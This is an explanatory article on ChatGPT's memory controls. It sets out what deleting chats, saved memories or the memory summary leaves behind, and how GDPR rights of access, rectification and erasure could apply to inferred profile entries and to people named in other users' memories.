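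ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button reduces future references to a subject without deleting the source. That may be all a user wants after a breakup, when the memory is accurate but unwelcome. It is the wrong choice for correcting a false statement, because ChatGPT could stop mentioning the statement while the source remains. The user would then find it harder to notice any effect the mistake still has.

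### What deletion removes

ChatGPT has several controls that look like ways to make it forget, and each leaves something behind.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the user's history | Any separate saved memory created from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalize answers | Mentions of the same fact in past chats |
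| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary is gone, and memory is off | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT can no longer read the app | Past chats that used content from it |

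To remove one fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat that mentions it, including archived ones, and check stored files and connected apps. Someone who mentioned a pregnancy in a dozen chats about food, travel and work would have to find and delete them all. OpenAI says deletions and memory updates can take time to take effect.

Deleting a chat may not delete what the system inferred from it. Suppose a user never mentions having migraines but asks about triggers in one chat, medication in another and dark glasses in a third, and the system records in the user's profile that they have migraines. If the user deletes the chat about medication, the other two may still support that inference. Even if the user deletes all three, the inference will disappear only if the system rechecks it against the remaining chats. OpenAI doesn't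 explain in its instructions whether the system does this, so the user may also need to check the summary afterward and delete the inference there, which is possible only if the summary shows it.

The same problem affects "Delete and turn off memory", which OpenAI describes as deleting the information shown in the summary. The summary doesn't show everything that ChatGPT can use, so it's unclear from this description what happens to the rest. Turning memory off should at least stop ChatGPT from using it to personalize answers, although OpenAI still allows limited use of past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

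OpenAI's help page sets no deadline for removing a deleted chat's influence from the memory summary. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports that the summary built from a deleted chat can survive for another 30 days, but the help page applies its 30-day limit to logs of deleted saved memories, which OpenAI keeps for safety and debugging, and to the removal of remembered information after a user turns off "Reference chat history".

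OpenAI turns the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated business workspaces. It also tells these customers not to enter protected health information when using the feature, because their health-privacy agreement with OpenAI doesn't cover the feature. Consumers who talk to ChatGPT about their health have to manage the risk themselves with the controls in the table.

### Rights under European law

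The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nearly any note about a user that a company stores under that user's account should qualify. GPT-4o applied the term much more narrowly in Dash and colleagues' study, where it labeled only 28% of saved memories as containing personal data.

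Inferences about a person can also be personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a professional exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in February 2018 apply the rights to correction and deletion to both a finished profile and the data used to build it. A sentence such as "has a fear of failure" in an assistant's profile of a user looks very much like the kind of assessment the ruling and guidelines covered, although neither dealt with chatbot memory.

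People can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which is how Dash and colleagues' participants obtained their records. The researchers could find the saved memories because ChatGPT left a trace in the conversation each time it stored one. Dreaming runs outside conversations, so a copy of someone's chats might not show what it wrote. To answer a request fully, a company would probably have to supply the profile, including relevant details that the summary page omits.

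The right to rectification lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. Correcting a wrongly recorded diet is straightforward, but a user may dispute an entry such as "has a fear of failure" without being able to disprove it easily. In *Nowak*, the court held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. Adding a statement could be a sensible solution for disputed entries, provided that the next update doesn't merge the statement and the entry into a compromise. A correction would be unlikely to satisfy this right if an overnight update removed it.

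The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it for its original purpose, or when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing it. Exceptions may allow the company to keep some records. If the right covers data about a past illness, the company would have to delete both the chats about it and any profile entry drawn from them, such as "has a history of depression".

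These rights also belong to people who have never used the assistant. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again", and ChatGPT can follow it only by keeping some record of Stan. If Stan lives in Europe, he can in principle ask what OpenAI holds about him and have mistakes corrected. But he has no summary page to read and probably doesn't know he appears in someone else's profile. OpenAI would also have trouble finding the right Stan among hundreds of millions of accounts, and it couldn't show him the entry without revealing something about the person who wrote it.
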